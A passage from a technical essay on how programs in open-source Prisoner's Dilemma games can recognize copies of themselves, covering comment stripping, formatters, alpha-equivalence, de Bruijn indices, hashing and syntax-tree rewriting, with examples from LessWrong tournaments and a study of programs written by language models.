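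Docstrings are harder to classify. A docstring is text at the start of a Python function that describes the function. Programmers use it like a comment, but the lexer treats it as an ordinary string, and a running program can read it and act on it. Token comparison keeps docstrings, so a copy of B with a docstring added doesn't match B. Removing docstrings before the comparison would be safe for B, because every program that then matched would be B's code plus descriptions that the code never reads. It would not be safe for a program that chose its move by reading its own docstring.

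### Why a regular expression is a poor substitute

Stripping comments with a regular expression (a pattern for searching text), as many programmers would, can make different programs look identical. In Python, the pattern `#.*` matches a "#" and everything after it on the same line, even when the "#" is inside a string and doesn't start a comment. Deleting the matches turns both `s = "#"` and `s = "#"; return D` into `s = "`, so a cooperative program that contains the first line would match an impostor that contains the second.

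B has no "#" in a string, but an opponent can still get past this pattern. Python ends a line at a newline, a carriage return, or the two together, while the pattern ends a comment only at a newline. An opponent can take B and insert a comment, a carriage return and an indented `return D` below the first line. The pattern deletes all of this as one comment, leaving B with an extra blank line, but Python ends the comment at the carriage return and runs `return D`.

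Adding a pattern for docstrings creates more openings. Suppose the normalizer first deletes everything between triple quotation marks, then deletes comments, and receives this program:

```
def play(me, opp):
    # """
    return D
    # """
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

For Python, the lines with quotation marks are comments, so the program always defects. The docstring pattern treats the quotation marks as the two ends of a string and deletes the first `return D` along with them. The comment pattern removes the leftover "#", and the result is B. If the normalizer applies the patterns in the opposite order, an opponent can use these two lines in place of the three between the first line and the test:

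```
    """ # """; return D
    """ # """
```

The comment pattern cuts off both lines after their opening quotation marks, and the docstring pattern then deletes the two sets of marks as if they enclosed a string. The result is again B, but Python runs `return D`.

A "#" starts a comment only if it is outside a string, and a quotation mark starts a string only if it is outside a comment. A lexer tracks both as it reads the text from left to right. A single, more elaborate pattern could do the same, but it would have to reproduce all of the language's string rules, which change. Since Python 3.12, for example, an expression in an f-string can contain the same quotation marks that enclose the string. Before that version, Python's own `tokenize` module was a separate implementation built on regular expressions, and it accepted some texts that the interpreter rejected. In JavaScript, a slash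 can mean division or begin a regular expression, depending on the code before it, so the lexer needs help from the parser.

### Formatters as normalizers

Well-known formatters such as gofmt, which comes with Go, and Black, for Python, put code into a standard layout. A player could run both programs through the same formatter and compare the results as plain text.

Black comes close to meeting the requirements for a safe normalizer. By default, it parses the program before and after formatting and leaves the file unchanged if the syntax trees differ. Two programs with the same formatted text therefore have the same syntax tree. Checking each program this way gives the same guarantee as a proof about the normalizer's rules. Black also tests idempotence by formatting its own output and reporting an error if anything changes. Its tree comparison allows a few exceptions, mainly for spacing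 inside docstrings, so a program that measures its own docstring could pass the check even if formatting changed its behaviour.

A formatter leaves too much in place to work as a normalizer for B, though. People format code they intend to keep reading, so both tools preserve comments, and V1 still fails to match B after formatting. Both also keep single blank lines between statements, and gofmt keeps many of the programmer's line breaks. Black spreads a list over several lines if a comma follows the last item, and otherwise puts the list on one line if it fits, so an optional comma can change the layout. Neither tool renames variables to a standard form or reorders operands.

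Black removes a few differences that would make a token comparison fail. It moves `return C` onto its own line, removes unnecessary parentheses around a test and replaces most single quotation marks with double ones. A normalizer could therefore run Black and then compare the tokens, ignoring comments. It must use the same version of Black on both programs, since Black's style sometimes changes.

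### Scheme programs as nested lists

The advice to ignore variable names came from the planning of a tournament that the online forum LessWrong held in 2013. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (AlexMennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, all in Scheme, a language of the Lisp family. Programs in these languages consist of nested lists, which a component called the reader builds from the text before anything runs. Each program in the tournament received its opponent as such a list. The reader had already removed comments, spaces and line breaks, so a Scheme version of V1 would have been indistinguishable from a Scheme version of B. One commenter called the formatting of the entries "generally atrocious", but it did not affect the lists that the programs received.

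The lists the programs received were also in the form that Scheme evaluates, so an opponent could not hide a statement from the comparison and still have Scheme run it, whereas the impostors above do this with regular expressions.

Scheme's `eq?` tests whether two values are the same object in memory, while `equal?` tests whether they have the same structure and contents. Scheme stores each symbol, such as C, only once, so `eq?` works for symbols. But reading the same text twice builds two separate lists, for which `eq?` returns false and `equal?` returns true. Before the tournament, somebody sketched a CliqueBot that compared itself with its opponent using `eq?`. On a platform that read the two players' files separately, it would have defected against an exact copy of itself.

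The tournament did not test self-comparison. Programs didn't play against themselves, and nobody could submit code copied from another entrant, so CliqueBot had no copies of itself to recognize. The three highest scorers ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Luck also mattered a great deal, since the official results came from a single run, in which three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter repeated the tournament 100 times, the official winner fell to third place.

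The last-place entry chose its move by searching the opponent's code for certain words. According to a commenter, it cooperated with one program because the code contained "quine", and would have cooperated with a simple DefectBot because that bot's code didn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

### Matching only part of a program

The 117-character test would have let each player add a private strategy after a shared opening. The objection that later code can undo the opening is especially serious in Python, where a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one. If B cooperated with every program that began with B's own text, an opponent could copy that text and add a second `play` function below it that always defects. Someone else pointed out that such a test might as well look for an agreed number anywhere in the opponent's code, which is even easier to satisfy.

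Another participant in the 2013 discussion posted a safer design, a template with one open slot. Each program carried a copy of the template and compared it with the opponent's list, element by element. Everything had to match except the contents of the slot. The slot was in the "else" branch of the test, so its code ran only if the opponent didn't fit the template. Two programs built on the template cooperated with each other, whatever their slots contained. The design therefore satisfies the equilibrium condition, although programs in the same class may treat outsiders quite differently. A shared opening gives no such guarantee, because the code after it may run even when the test succeeds.

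The template never played because AlexMennen ruled that using it would count as copying. It had already split into incompatible versions, which is the usual problem with CliqueBot. The first version recorded the time unnecessarily, and another participant posted one without that step.

### The CloneBot check

Seven years later, players in another LessWrong contest, *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020), used shared code with a private section. Contestants could submit programs in Python or Hy, a Lisp dialect that runs on Python. In each turn of a match, both programs chose a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next round. A program could read its opponent's source code, but the game automatically gave identical copies the best possible result against each other,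 so players needed code comparison only to cooperate with other people's programs.

A group of players agreed to submit versions of a program called CloneBot, each made of shared code followed by a payload containing the member's own strategy. The clones would cooperate with each other until round 90, when the payloads would take over. To recognize another clone, CloneBot cleaned up both source texts, then checked that the code before the payload was identical in both and that every line after that point began with at least eight spaces. Without the indentation check, a program could match the shared opening and then use a less-indented line to end the current function and redefine something above it.

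The cleaning step split the text into lines with Python's `splitlines`, then joined them with ordinary newlines. One member had suggested allowing for operating systems' different line endings, a harmless type 1 difference. But `splitlines` also splits at several other control characters, including the group separator, which Python's lexer does not treat as the end of a line.

An entrant called Multicore joined the group, planning to get around the check, and found this discrepancy after more than eight hours of work. Multicore first tried the form feed character, but the cleaning step turned it into a newline. Mixing tabs and spaces to change the indentation failed because Python 3 rejects ambiguous mixtures. The successful version replaced the newlines in part of the shared code with group separators, starting at a comment. In simplified form, with `<GS>` for the separator, it looked like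 this:

```
        # comment<GS>        shared code<GS>        more shared code
        Multicore's own code
```

Cleaning split the first line into three, and the shared code matched. But when Python ran the original text, the comment continued to the end of the first line, so Python skipped the shared code and ran Multicore's own code from the start of the game.

After passing the check, Multicore's program cooperated with the clones and was written to do so until round 90, but unlike them it could exploit weak programs in the meantime. It won the contest, and *The Darwin Game*'s concluding post shows it taking the lead sometime between rounds 21 and 40. The clones died out before round 90, so their payloads never ran. It's hard to say how much passing the check contributed to the win. Multicore attributed a good part of the advantage to giving way to aggressive opponents early on, and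 the group had won an earlier run of the contest in which the game engine had bugs.

*The Darwin Game*'s post on the first two rounds quotes an outsider who warned the group beforehand by asking how surprised the members would be if somebody got past the code check and defected. The group's organizer had deliberately left an obvious flaw in the check, hoping to find trustworthy members who would report it and could then look for subtler flaws. Only one person reported it, and the organizer didn't trust that person enough.

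CloneBot accepted Multicore's program only because of the step meant to make the comparison more tolerant. A plain comparison of the shared text would have rejected it, because a group separator isn't a newline. The carriage-return attack on B works the other way round, because Python ends a line where the regular expression does not. In both cases the comparer and the interpreter end a comment at different places, and an opponent puts code between them.

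The comparer must read the text exactly as the interpreter does. The most reliable way is to use the same version of the interpreter's own lexer on the same characters, and to discard only what the interpreter ignores. The platform could also run the normal forms instead of the original texts. Two programs with the same normal form would then run as the same program, so a false match would be impossible. A faulty normalizer could still change what a program does, but an opponent could no longer hide code from the comparison.

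Other entrants used rougher textual checks. To guard against malicious code, Multicore's program simulated an opponent only if its source contained at most two opening parentheses. One harmless program failed this test because its author had written an optional pair of parentheses after the class name. Another entrant, Measure, assembled the word "globals" from single letters so that a text search for it would find nothing.

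### Programs written by language models

People wrote the programs in these contests, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write programs instead. They first tested whether models could understand such programs by having them predict whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time with the original code and 88.0 percent after the researchers removed comments and docstrings and replaced the class names. It was still right 84.2 percent of the time after they replaced all names with meaningless strings, so it evidently relied very little on comments, docstrings or descriptive names.

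In the next experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds. Each program received its own source text, its opponent's text and the moves so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where the opponent's text went inside each program and found that the programs used it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models switched from analysing code to simple rules based on the opponent's earlier moves, such as copying the last one. CliqueBot's setting is a one-shot game with no earlier moves, so this result may not apply there.

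Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried to make exact comparison less fragile. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using string operations, regular expressions and keyword searches. In each of ten runs, two independently written programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round.

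It isn't clear that comparing code contributed much to this. The instructions also recommended cooperating at first and copying the opponent's moves if the analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round. The experiment also didn't include an opponent that tried to look similar and then defect. Some of the suggested checks would have been easy to fool, such as counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code. The instructions also suggested that programs consider cooperating if the opponent's code had fewer than five lines. B has five lines, but putting each `return` on the same line as its test or `else` reduces that to three.

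## Variable names and alpha-equivalence

Token comparison fails to match B with V2, which calls its second parameter `other` instead of `opp`. A normalizer should ignore this difference but keep the names C and D, because swapping them turns B into the impostor, X.

### Bound and free names

A name is bound if the program itself introduces it, for example as a parameter, and free if its meaning comes from outside. In B, `me` and `opp` are bound, while `norm`, `C` and `D` are free because the platform supplies them. (`play` is an awkward case. B introduces the name, but the platform uses it to find the function, so the normalizer has to keep it.)

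Researchers usually study names in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every expression is a name, a function, or one expression applied to another. In this language, λx.t is the function that takes an argument x and returns t. Three rules give the set of free names, FV, of any expression:

- FV(x) = {x}
- FV(t u) = FV(t) ∪ FV(u), where t u means t applied to u
- FV(λx.t) = FV(t) − {x}

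Written this way, B is λme.λopp.body. The free names of the body are `me`, `opp`, `norm`, `C` and `D`. The inner λ binds `opp` and the outer one binds `me`, so the free names of B are `norm`, `C` and `D`, which the platform supplies.

Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if renaming bound names can turn one into the other. A single renaming step replaces λx.t with λy.t′, where t′ is t with y in place of every free x. The new name must not already occur in t. Otherwise the step may accidentally bind a free name, which is called capture. For instance, renaming `opp` to `C` would make the line `return C` return the opponent's source text instead of a move.

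This mistake can occur in normalizers too. Suppose `norm` renames the two parameters to `p0` and `p1`. A program that tests `norm(p1) == norm(me)` without defining `p1` then gets the same normal form as B, although it crashes when run. The simplest precaution is to use placeholders that are not legal names, such as `%0`.

As with comments, the normalizer must follow the interpreter's rules. In Python, assigning to a name anywhere in a function normally makes it local to the whole function, so adding the line `C = D` at the top of B's body would make `C` bound, and the program would always defect. Python's `symtable` module shows how the compiler classifies each name.

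### De Bruijn indices

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn devised a notation that needs no bound names. A number replaces each occurrence of a bound name and counts how many other λs lie between that occurrence and the λ that introduces it. B converts as follows, treating its two parameters as two nested functions:

```
λme. λopp.  if norm(opp) == norm(me) then C else D
λme. λopp.  if norm(%0)  == norm(me) then C else D
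λme. λopp.  if norm(%0)  == norm(%1) then C else D
λ.   λ.     if norm(%0)  == norm(%1) then C else D
```

The nearest λ to `opp` is its own, so its index is 0. The λ for `opp` lies between `me` and the λ for `me`, so the index of `me` is 1. With the indices in place, the names after the λs serve no purpose, and the last step drops them. V2 goes through the same steps:

```
λme. λother.  if norm(other) == norm(me) then C else D
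λme. λother.  if norm(%0)    == norm(me) then C else D
λme. λother.  if norm(%0)    == norm(%1) then C else D
λ.   λ.       if norm(%0)    == norm(%1) then C else D
```

The last lines are identical, so B and V2 match. V3, which swaps the two sides of the test, becomes `norm(%1) == norm(%0)` and still doesn't match. A program that begins `def play(opp, me)` but is otherwise identical to B doesn't match either. Its names refer to different arguments than B's do, so it has the same normal form as V3.

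Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers (2024) prove in *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* that expressions without free names are equivalent exactly when their de Bruijn forms are identical. B has free names, but they mean the same thing in every program on the platform, so the normalizer can treat them as fixed symbols and use the de Bruijn form as a canonical form for alpha-equivalence. *A simple formalization of alpha-equivalence* (2025) includes a procedure for deciding alpha-equivalence, with a machine-checked formalization in the proof assistant Rocq. It covers the lambda calculus but not Python, whose scope rules are more complicated.

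Variables that a function introduces by assignment, like `x` in V4, need a small extension. In *Finding duplicated code with tools from your CS course*, the programmer purplesyringa treats each such variable as opening a new scope, so the variable gets an index like any other. A simpler method numbers local names in the order the function introduces them. This works just as well for comparing complete programs, but not for comparing fragments, because a fragment's numbers depend on the code before it.

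Once normalization removes differences in layout and bound names, B, V1 and V2 form one class. Two programmers who each pick one of the eight versions at random now match with probability 14/64, and their expected payoff rises from about 1.31 to 1.44.

### Blind and consistent renaming

Clone detectors often use cruder methods. The crudest is blind renaming, which replaces every name with the same placeholder. CCFinder, a well-known token-based detector, does this, and also replaces constants. Blind renaming turns B into this:

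```
def N(N, N):
    if N(N) == N(N):
        return N
    else:
        return N
```

Blind renaming gives V2 and V3 the same normal form as B. If all programmers were honest, it would do better than alpha-equivalence, with an expected payoff of about 1.63. But as with Tronicek's token sequences, X and Y have this normal form too, so B cooperates with both and they defect. Roy and Cordy expected token-based detectors to find renamed copies well but, for this reason, to report many false positives.

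Consistent renaming requires a one-to-one correspondence between the names in the two programs. Brenda Baker developed a method for this called parameterized matching and used it in the detector Dup, the only tool in Roy and Cordy's comparison that finds such clones directly. Baker's encoding replaces the first occurrence of each name with 0, and each later occurrence with the distance back to the previous one. If every name counts as replaceable, and distances count B's 25 visible tokens, the encodings are:

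```
B   def 0 ( 0 , 0 ) : if 0 ( 6 ) == 5 ( 13 ) : return 0 else : return 0
V3  def 0 ( 0 , 0 ) : if 0 ( 8 ) == 5 ( 11 ) : return 0 else : return 0
X   def 0 ( 0 , 0 ) : if 0 ( 6 ) == 5 ( 13 ) : return 0 else : return 0
Y   def 0 ( 0 , 0 ) : if 0 ( 6 ) == 5 ( 13 ) : return 0 else : return 4
```

In B, for example, the 6 means that `opp` last appeared six tokens earlier, in the list of parameters. Distances suit a detector that searches for repeated fragments in a long file, because when it cuts out a fragment, it only has to change a number to 0 if the previous occurrence lies outside the fragment.

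The encoding distinguishes Y from B because Y uses D twice and B uses it once. But X exchanges C and D consistently, so the encoding gives X and B the same form, and B cooperates while X defects.

Keeping C and D fixed would exclude X but would not make B safe. An opponent can take B and replace both occurrences of `norm` with `id`, a built-in Python function that identifies an object by its place in memory. The two players' texts are different objects, so `id(opp) == id(me)` is false and the opponent defects. Under consistent renaming, `id` pairs with `norm` and the two programs match, so B cooperates. A safe normalizer must leave all free names unchanged.

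| Program | Blind renaming | Consistent renaming of all names | Renaming of bound names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, renamed parameter | match | match | match |
| V3, swapped operands | match | no match | no match |
| Y, always defects | match | no match | no match |
| X, exchanged outputs | match | match | no match |
| B with `id` for `norm` | match | match | no match |

Baker's method can roughly produce the last column, since it allows some symbols to be fixed and others replaceable, but it would miss some matches because it doesn't account for scope. Suppose a program has two helper functions that both call their parameter `x`, and a second program is identical except that the parameters are called `x` and `y`. The programs are alpha-equivalent, but there is no one-to-one correspondence between their names, since `x` would have to correspond to both `x` and `y`. De Bruijn indices handle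 this case because they treat each function separately.

Literals cause the same trouble as free names. Suppose the platform represents the moves as the strings "C" and "D". If the normalizer replaces every string with a placeholder `STR`, both branches of B become `return STR`, and so do both branches of X and of Y. If it gives each distinct string its own placeholder, it rejects Y but still accepts X. A program never binds a literal, so the normalizer can't safely rename one. It can ignore how the programmer wrote the value, such as whether a string has single or double quotation marks.

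### Hashing modulo alpha-equivalence

Normal forms are easier to store and compare as hashes, which are short numbers that are rarely the same for different inputs. It is simple to convert a complete program to de Bruijn form and hash the result, but much harder to compute a hash for every part of a program at once. Compilers need the hashes of the parts to find repeated expressions, and a normalizer might need them to sort the parts into an order that doesn't depend on their names.

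De Bruijn indices don't work for parts. Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence*, give this example, in which `\` stands for λ:

```
\t. foo (\x. x+t) (\y. \x. x+t)
```

De Bruijn indices can differ between two copies of the same function. If `\x. x+t` occurs twice with the same `t`, but `t` is one λ further from its binder in the second copy, the copies become `\. %0+%1` and `\. %0+%2`. Different functions can also get the same indices, as `\x. t*(x+1)` and `\x. y*(x+1)` can even when `t` and `y` are different variables.

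One remedy, which the Lean theorem prover uses, is to replace only the names that the part itself binds with indices and keep all other names. However, the computer has to go through the whole body again at every λ to replace that λ's name, so the time can grow with the square of the program's length.

Maziarz and colleagues avoid this by summarizing each part as a structure, in which a blank replaces every variable, and a map that lists each free name and the positions where it occurs. For example, `x+2` and `y+2` have the same structure, a blank plus 2, but their maps list different names. When a λ binds `x`, the method removes the entry for `x` from the map and attaches its positions to the λ in the structure. It does the same for `y`. This removes the names, so `λx.x+2` and `λy.y+2` have the same summary.

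For B, the method removes `opp` and then `me`, which leaves a map of the positions of `norm`, `C` and `D`. X has the same structure, but its map puts `C` in the "else" branch and `D` in the "then" branch, so the summaries differ.

The method hashes each entry in the map and combines the results with bitwise XOR to get a hash for the whole map. Applying XOR with an entry's hash again removes that entry without recomputing the rest. When two parts join, the method updates only the positions in the smaller map. Each time it updates an occurrence's positions, that occurrence therefore ends up in an expression at least twice as large as before, which can happen at most log₂ n times in a program of size n. This gives at most about n log n updates, each taking up to log n steps to find its entry, so the total time is O(n log² n).

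Hashes introduce a new source of false matches, since two different programs can have the same hash by chance. Maziarz and colleagues show that for two expressions that are not alpha-equivalent, with sizes |e₁| and |e₂| and a hash of b bits, the probability is at most

5(|e₁| + |e₂|) / 2ᵇ

For two expressions of size 1,000 and a 128-bit hash, this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the proof assumes a hash function chosen at random, independently of the programs. In a program game, an opponent who knows the function in advance can search for a defecting program with the same hash as B. The platform can prevent this by choosing the function after the players submit their programs, or by comparing the full normal forms whenever the hashes match.

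Blaauwbroek and colleagues use a somewhat different notion of equivalence, in which the surrounding program determines what a part's free variables mean. Their example contains the expression `x t` four times:

```
λt. (λx. x t (λy. x t)) (λz. λx. x t (λy. x t))
```

The two functions that begin with λx are the same, but Maziarz and colleagues first give every binder a different name, so `x t` becomes `x₁ t` in one function and `x₂ t` in the other, and their method treats these as different. Blaauwbroek and colleagues treat all four as equal. They replace each variable with a label that contains the entire function that introduced it, so every part carries its own context. A naive implementation takes quadratic time, but they reduce this to O(n log n) by delaying most of the replacements. However, a change in one place can alter the hash of every part, whereas Maziarz and colleagues can update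 their hashes after a small edit. The two notions agree on complete programs, so a player using B can use either.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues applied their method to over a hundred projects in Coq (now called Rocq), which contained more than 520,000 definitions, theorems and proofs. Storing each repeated part once shrank the resulting graph by 88 percent, from over 2 billion nodes to about 250 million.

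A follow-up post by purplesyringa, *Faster comparison modulo α-equivalence*, reduces the time for hashing every part to O(n). Each symbol contributes to the hash separately, depending on its position, so the algorithm can replace a name with an index by adding a correction. A second algorithm checks the hashes for collisions, also in linear time, and a third avoids random choices but takes O(n log n) time. The fast version needs the whole program at the start, so it loses the easy updates. These results come from a blog rather than a reviewed paper, though the post includes proofs.

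People do write the same thing under different names. In *Automatic Goal Clone Detection in Rocq*, Ghanbari (2025) searched 40 Rocq projects for goals (statements that an author has to prove along the way) that were alpha-equivalent, counting only those with proofs of at least five lines. Half the projects contained at least one pair. The average was 27.73 pairs per project, but the median was only 0.5, and two projects accounted for 60 percent of the total. Some pairs had identical proofs and others had entirely different ones. Ghanbari couldn't tell whether authors had copied the identical proofs or written them again, so the figures are weak evidence of how often independent authors write the same text.

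When Ghanbari's tool compares goals from different proofs, a free name such as `n` may be a number in one and a list in another, so two goals can look the same but mean different things. The tool therefore binds free names before comparing, by adding "for all n of this type" to the front of each goal. To save time, it considers only names from the immediate context, which Ghanbari acknowledges could cause false positives. B's free names don't need to be bound, because the platform in a program game supplies the same `norm`, `C` and `D` to everyone.

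### Definitions in any order

Longer programs usually contain several functions, which programmers can write in different orders. The order doesn't affect how a Python program behaves, provided that no two functions share a name and nothing calls a function before it is defined. Putting each function after the ones it uses is impossible when two functions call each other.

Schmidt-Schauß, Rau and Sabel (2013), in *Algorithms for Extended Alpha-Equivalence and Complexity*, proved that deciding whether two programs are equivalent up to renaming variables and reordering definitions is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or proved that none exists.

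The proof turns any network into a set of definitions. Each point becomes a constant, such as `v1 = a`, and each arrow becomes a definition that mentions two points, such as `x13 = c(v1, v3)` for an arrow from point 1 to point 3. If neither names nor order matter, two sets of definitions are equivalent exactly when their networks have the same pattern of arrows.

In this construction, the main expression uses none of the definitions. Schmidt-Schauß and colleagues show that the difficulty comes entirely from such unused definitions. If the normalizer removes them first, it can decide equivalence in O(n log n). For a Python program, it would start at `play`, read from left to right, and number each helper function when its name first appears. Then it would read the helpers in numerical order, numbering any new ones the same way. Every remaining function gets a number that doesn't depend on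 the functions' original names or the order in which they were defined.

Removing unused definitions also protects the platform, because an opponent could otherwise submit a program full of them to make `norm` run out of time. Before removing a definition, the normalizer must check that it is unused and that executing it does nothing beyond defining the name. In Python, for example, a parameter's default value can contain a function call, which runs when Python executes the definition.

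Matching a program against a template brings the difficulty back. *Nominal Unification and Matching of Higher Order Expressions with Recursive Let* (2021) shows that, when definitions can come in any order, matching an expression to a pattern with a single blank is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, even if the expression has no unused definitions. The template from the 2013 tournament discussion also had a single blank, but it was easy to check because everything else had to appear in a fixed order.

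A normalizer could go further and treat recursive definitions as equal if they produce the same result when expanded forever. A function that calls itself would then match a pair of identical functions that call each other. *From Compactifying Lambda-Letrec Terms to Recognizing Regular-Expression Processes* (2024) does this by translating the definitions into finite automata (machines with a finite number of states), which standard algorithms can reduce to the smallest equivalent machine.

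### Unison

The programming language Unison identifies each definition by a hash of its syntax tree and stores the name separately, as a label for human readers. Before hashing, Unison replaces local variables with numbers and references to other definitions with those definitions' hashes. Renaming a function therefore changes neither its own hash nor the hash of any function that uses it. When definitions refer to each other, Unison hashes them as a group and identifies each by its position in the group.

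On a platform built this way, `norm` could simply look up the hash of `play`. B and V2 would have the same hash, and X would have a different one as long as C and D had different hashes. Unused definitions would have no effect, because the hash covers only what `play` refers to, directly or through other functions. The order of independent functions wouldn't matter either. Unlike ordinary alpha-equivalence, hashing also matches programs that use different names for the same outside definition, for instance because one imports `C` under another name.

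Definitions can also have the same structure but different meanings. Unison therefore lets programmers declare a data type unique, which gives it its own identity even if another type has the same structure. C and D need similar protection, since their names may be the only difference between them.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues suggest Unison as a possible use for their hashing method.

### When names affect behaviour

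Renaming a bound name is harmless only if nothing looks the name up while the program runs. Python's `eval` function, which runs a string as code, does exactly that. This program cooperates with programs that match it:

```
def play(me, opp):
    a = C
    b = D
    if norm(opp) == norm(me):
        return eval("a")
    else:
        return D
```

An opponent can swap `a` and `b` in the two assignments. The normalizer replaces both variables with numbers but leaves the string `"a"` unchanged, so the two programs get the same normal form. But the opponent's `eval("a")` now returns D, which lets it exploit the original.

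Programs can also use reflection to inspect their own code, including variable names, while they run. In Python, `locals()` returns a function's variables and their names. In program games this is even simpler, because every program receives its own source as `me` and can check whether it contains the word "other". If a program carries a copy of its source in a string, a normalizer that works on tokens doesn't recognize the variable names inside that string.

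B is safe from these attacks. `eval` and `locals` are free names, which the normalizer keeps, so any program that uses them has a different normal form from B. Disguising the word "eval" doesn't help, because that takes code that B doesn't contain. B also passes `me` only to `norm` and never searches the text of `me`, and any program with the same normal form must do the same. The attacks endanger other players, whose programs do use these features. A cautious normalizer would leave all names in such programs unchanged, even though it would miss some matches.

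Renaming parameters can also break a program if the platform passes arguments by keyword. With the call `play(me=..., opp=...)`, for example, V2 crashes because it has no parameter called `opp`. The platform should pass the two texts by position, or the normalizer must keep the parameter names.

Finally, code outside the program may use a name that the program defines, as the platform does with `play`. Suppose an honest program contains B's function under the name `play` and a second function, `punish`, that always defects. An opponent copies the file and swaps the two names. If the normalizer numbered the functions by their order in the file and dropped their names, both files would have the same normal form, but the platform would run B's function in the original and the always-defecting function in the copy.

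## Rewriting the syntax tree

After a normalizer has removed layout and bound names, V3 (swapped operands), V4 (an unused assignment) and V5 (a negated test with exchanged branches) still don't match B. To remove these differences, the normalizer has to change the programs' structure. It usually does this by parsing each program into an abstract syntax tree and applying rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern in the tree with another that does the same thing.

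With its parameters numbered as before, B has this tree:

```
function play (2 parameters)
  if
    test:  ==
             norm(%0)
             norm(%1)
    then:  return C
    else:  return D
```

Parsing already removes a few differences. The tree contains no parentheses and doesn't record whether `return C` was on its own line, so the variants that token comparison rejected for those reasons now match B. Python's parser also turns `elif` into an `else` with another `if` inside it, and stores `1.000` and `1.0` as the same number.

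### The rules and when they are safe

In this table, `a`, `b`, `e` and `t` stand for expressions, and `P` and `Q` for blocks of statements.

| Rule | Before | After | Safe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand shorthand | `n += 1` | `n = n + 1` | `n` is a number |
| Expand `!=` | `a != b` | `not a == b` | `a` and `b` have built-in types such as strings or numbers |
| Supply a missing `else` | `if t: P`, then `Q` | `if t: P else: Q` | `P` always ends by returning |
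| Fold constants | `2 * 3` | `6` | the operation can't fail, and the interpreter would get the same result |
| Fix the order of branches | `if not t: P else: Q` | `if t: Q else: P` | always |
| Sort operands | `b == a` | `a == b` | the operator is symmetric for these types, and it doesn't matter which operand runs first |
| Remove unused assignments | `x = e` | nothing | nothing reads `x`, and running `e` does nothing except produce a value |
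| Inline single-use variables | `x = e`, then `f(x)` | `f(e)` | the program reads `x` exactly once, and nothing that runs in between affects `e` or depends on it |
| Order independent statements | `Q`, then `P` | `P`, then `Q` | neither changes a variable that the other uses, neither returns, and at most one can fail or have side effects |

V3 needs only the sorting rule. In a fixed alphabetical order, `norm(%0)` comes before `norm(%1)`:

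```
if norm(%1) == norm(%0): return C  else: return D
if norm(%0) == norm(%1): return C  else: return D     sort operands
```

In V4, the assignment introduces a new innermost variable, so `x` has index 0, and `opp` and `me` move up to 1 and 2. Once the normalizer has deleted the assignment, it has to number the variables again:

```
x = 0;  if norm(%1) == norm(%2): return C  else: return D
        if norm(%0) == norm(%1): return C  else: return D     remove x, renumber
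```

V5 takes two steps:

```
if norm(%0) != norm(%1):      return D  else: return C
if not norm(%0) == norm(%1):  return D  else: return C     expand !=
if norm(%0) == norm(%1):      return C  else: return D     exchange branches
```

All three become B. None of the rules applies to X, which keeps its exchanged outputs and still doesn't match. Six of the eight versions of B are now in one class, and V6 and V7 are each in a separate class, so two programmers who pick at random match with probability 38/64. Their expected payoff rises from 1.44 to 2.19.

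The branch rule swaps the branches only when it also removes a `not`. A simpler rule that sorted the two branches alphabetically would turn X into B and create a false match.

Sorting has to come after renaming. Suppose another programmer calls the parameters `own` and `foe` and writes `norm(foe) == norm(own)`, which is B with different names. Sorting by the original names would leave `foe` in front of `own` but move `me` in front of `opp` in B. The two programs would then have their operands in opposite orders and no longer match.

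### Side effects and exceptions

If a normalizer ignores one of the side conditions, an opponent can use the rule to disguise a defecting program as B. For example, an opponent could add this line above B's test:

```
    x = globals().update(C=D)
```

Nothing reads `x`, so a careless normalizer deletes the line and gets B. But if the platform stores the two actions as ordinary global variables, running the line makes the name `C` mean D, so the program returns D whether or not the test succeeds. Keeping free names unchanged doesn't prevent this, because the normalizer deletes `globals` along with the line.

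The line `x = 1 / 0` has no side effects, but it stops the program with an error. If the normalizer deletes it, B cooperates with a program that crashes, and B would score 0 under the 2013 tournament's rules.

Deleting code that never runs can also be unsafe. Suppose an opponent adds `C = 0` at the end of B, after both branches have returned. Python never reaches this line, but the assignment still makes `C` local, so `return C` fails. A normalizer that deletes unreachable code before classifying names would turn this program into B. If it classifies names first, the `C` in `return C` becomes a numbered local variable, and the program doesn't match B.

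No algorithm can decide in general whether an expression has side effects or fails. A practical normalizer therefore needs a list of expressions known to be harmless, such as literals, the platform's constants and calls to `norm`, and should leave everything else where it is, even though it will miss some matches.

Inlining is risky for similar reasons. Given `old = move`, then `move = D`, then `return old`, a normalizer that inlines `old` without accounting for the second assignment produces `return move`, which returns D instead of the earlier value of `move`. Inlining a variable that is read inside a loop would make the program compute the expression many times instead of once.

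The shorthand rule depends on types, which a Python syntax tree doesn't show. If `n` is a list, `n += [1]` changes that list for every variable that refers to it, whereas `n = n + [1]` builds a new list and leaves the old one unchanged. Sorting operands also depends on types, because `+` adds numbers but joins strings, and `"a" + "b"` isn't `"b" + "a"`.

### Short-circuit evaluation and floating-point numbers

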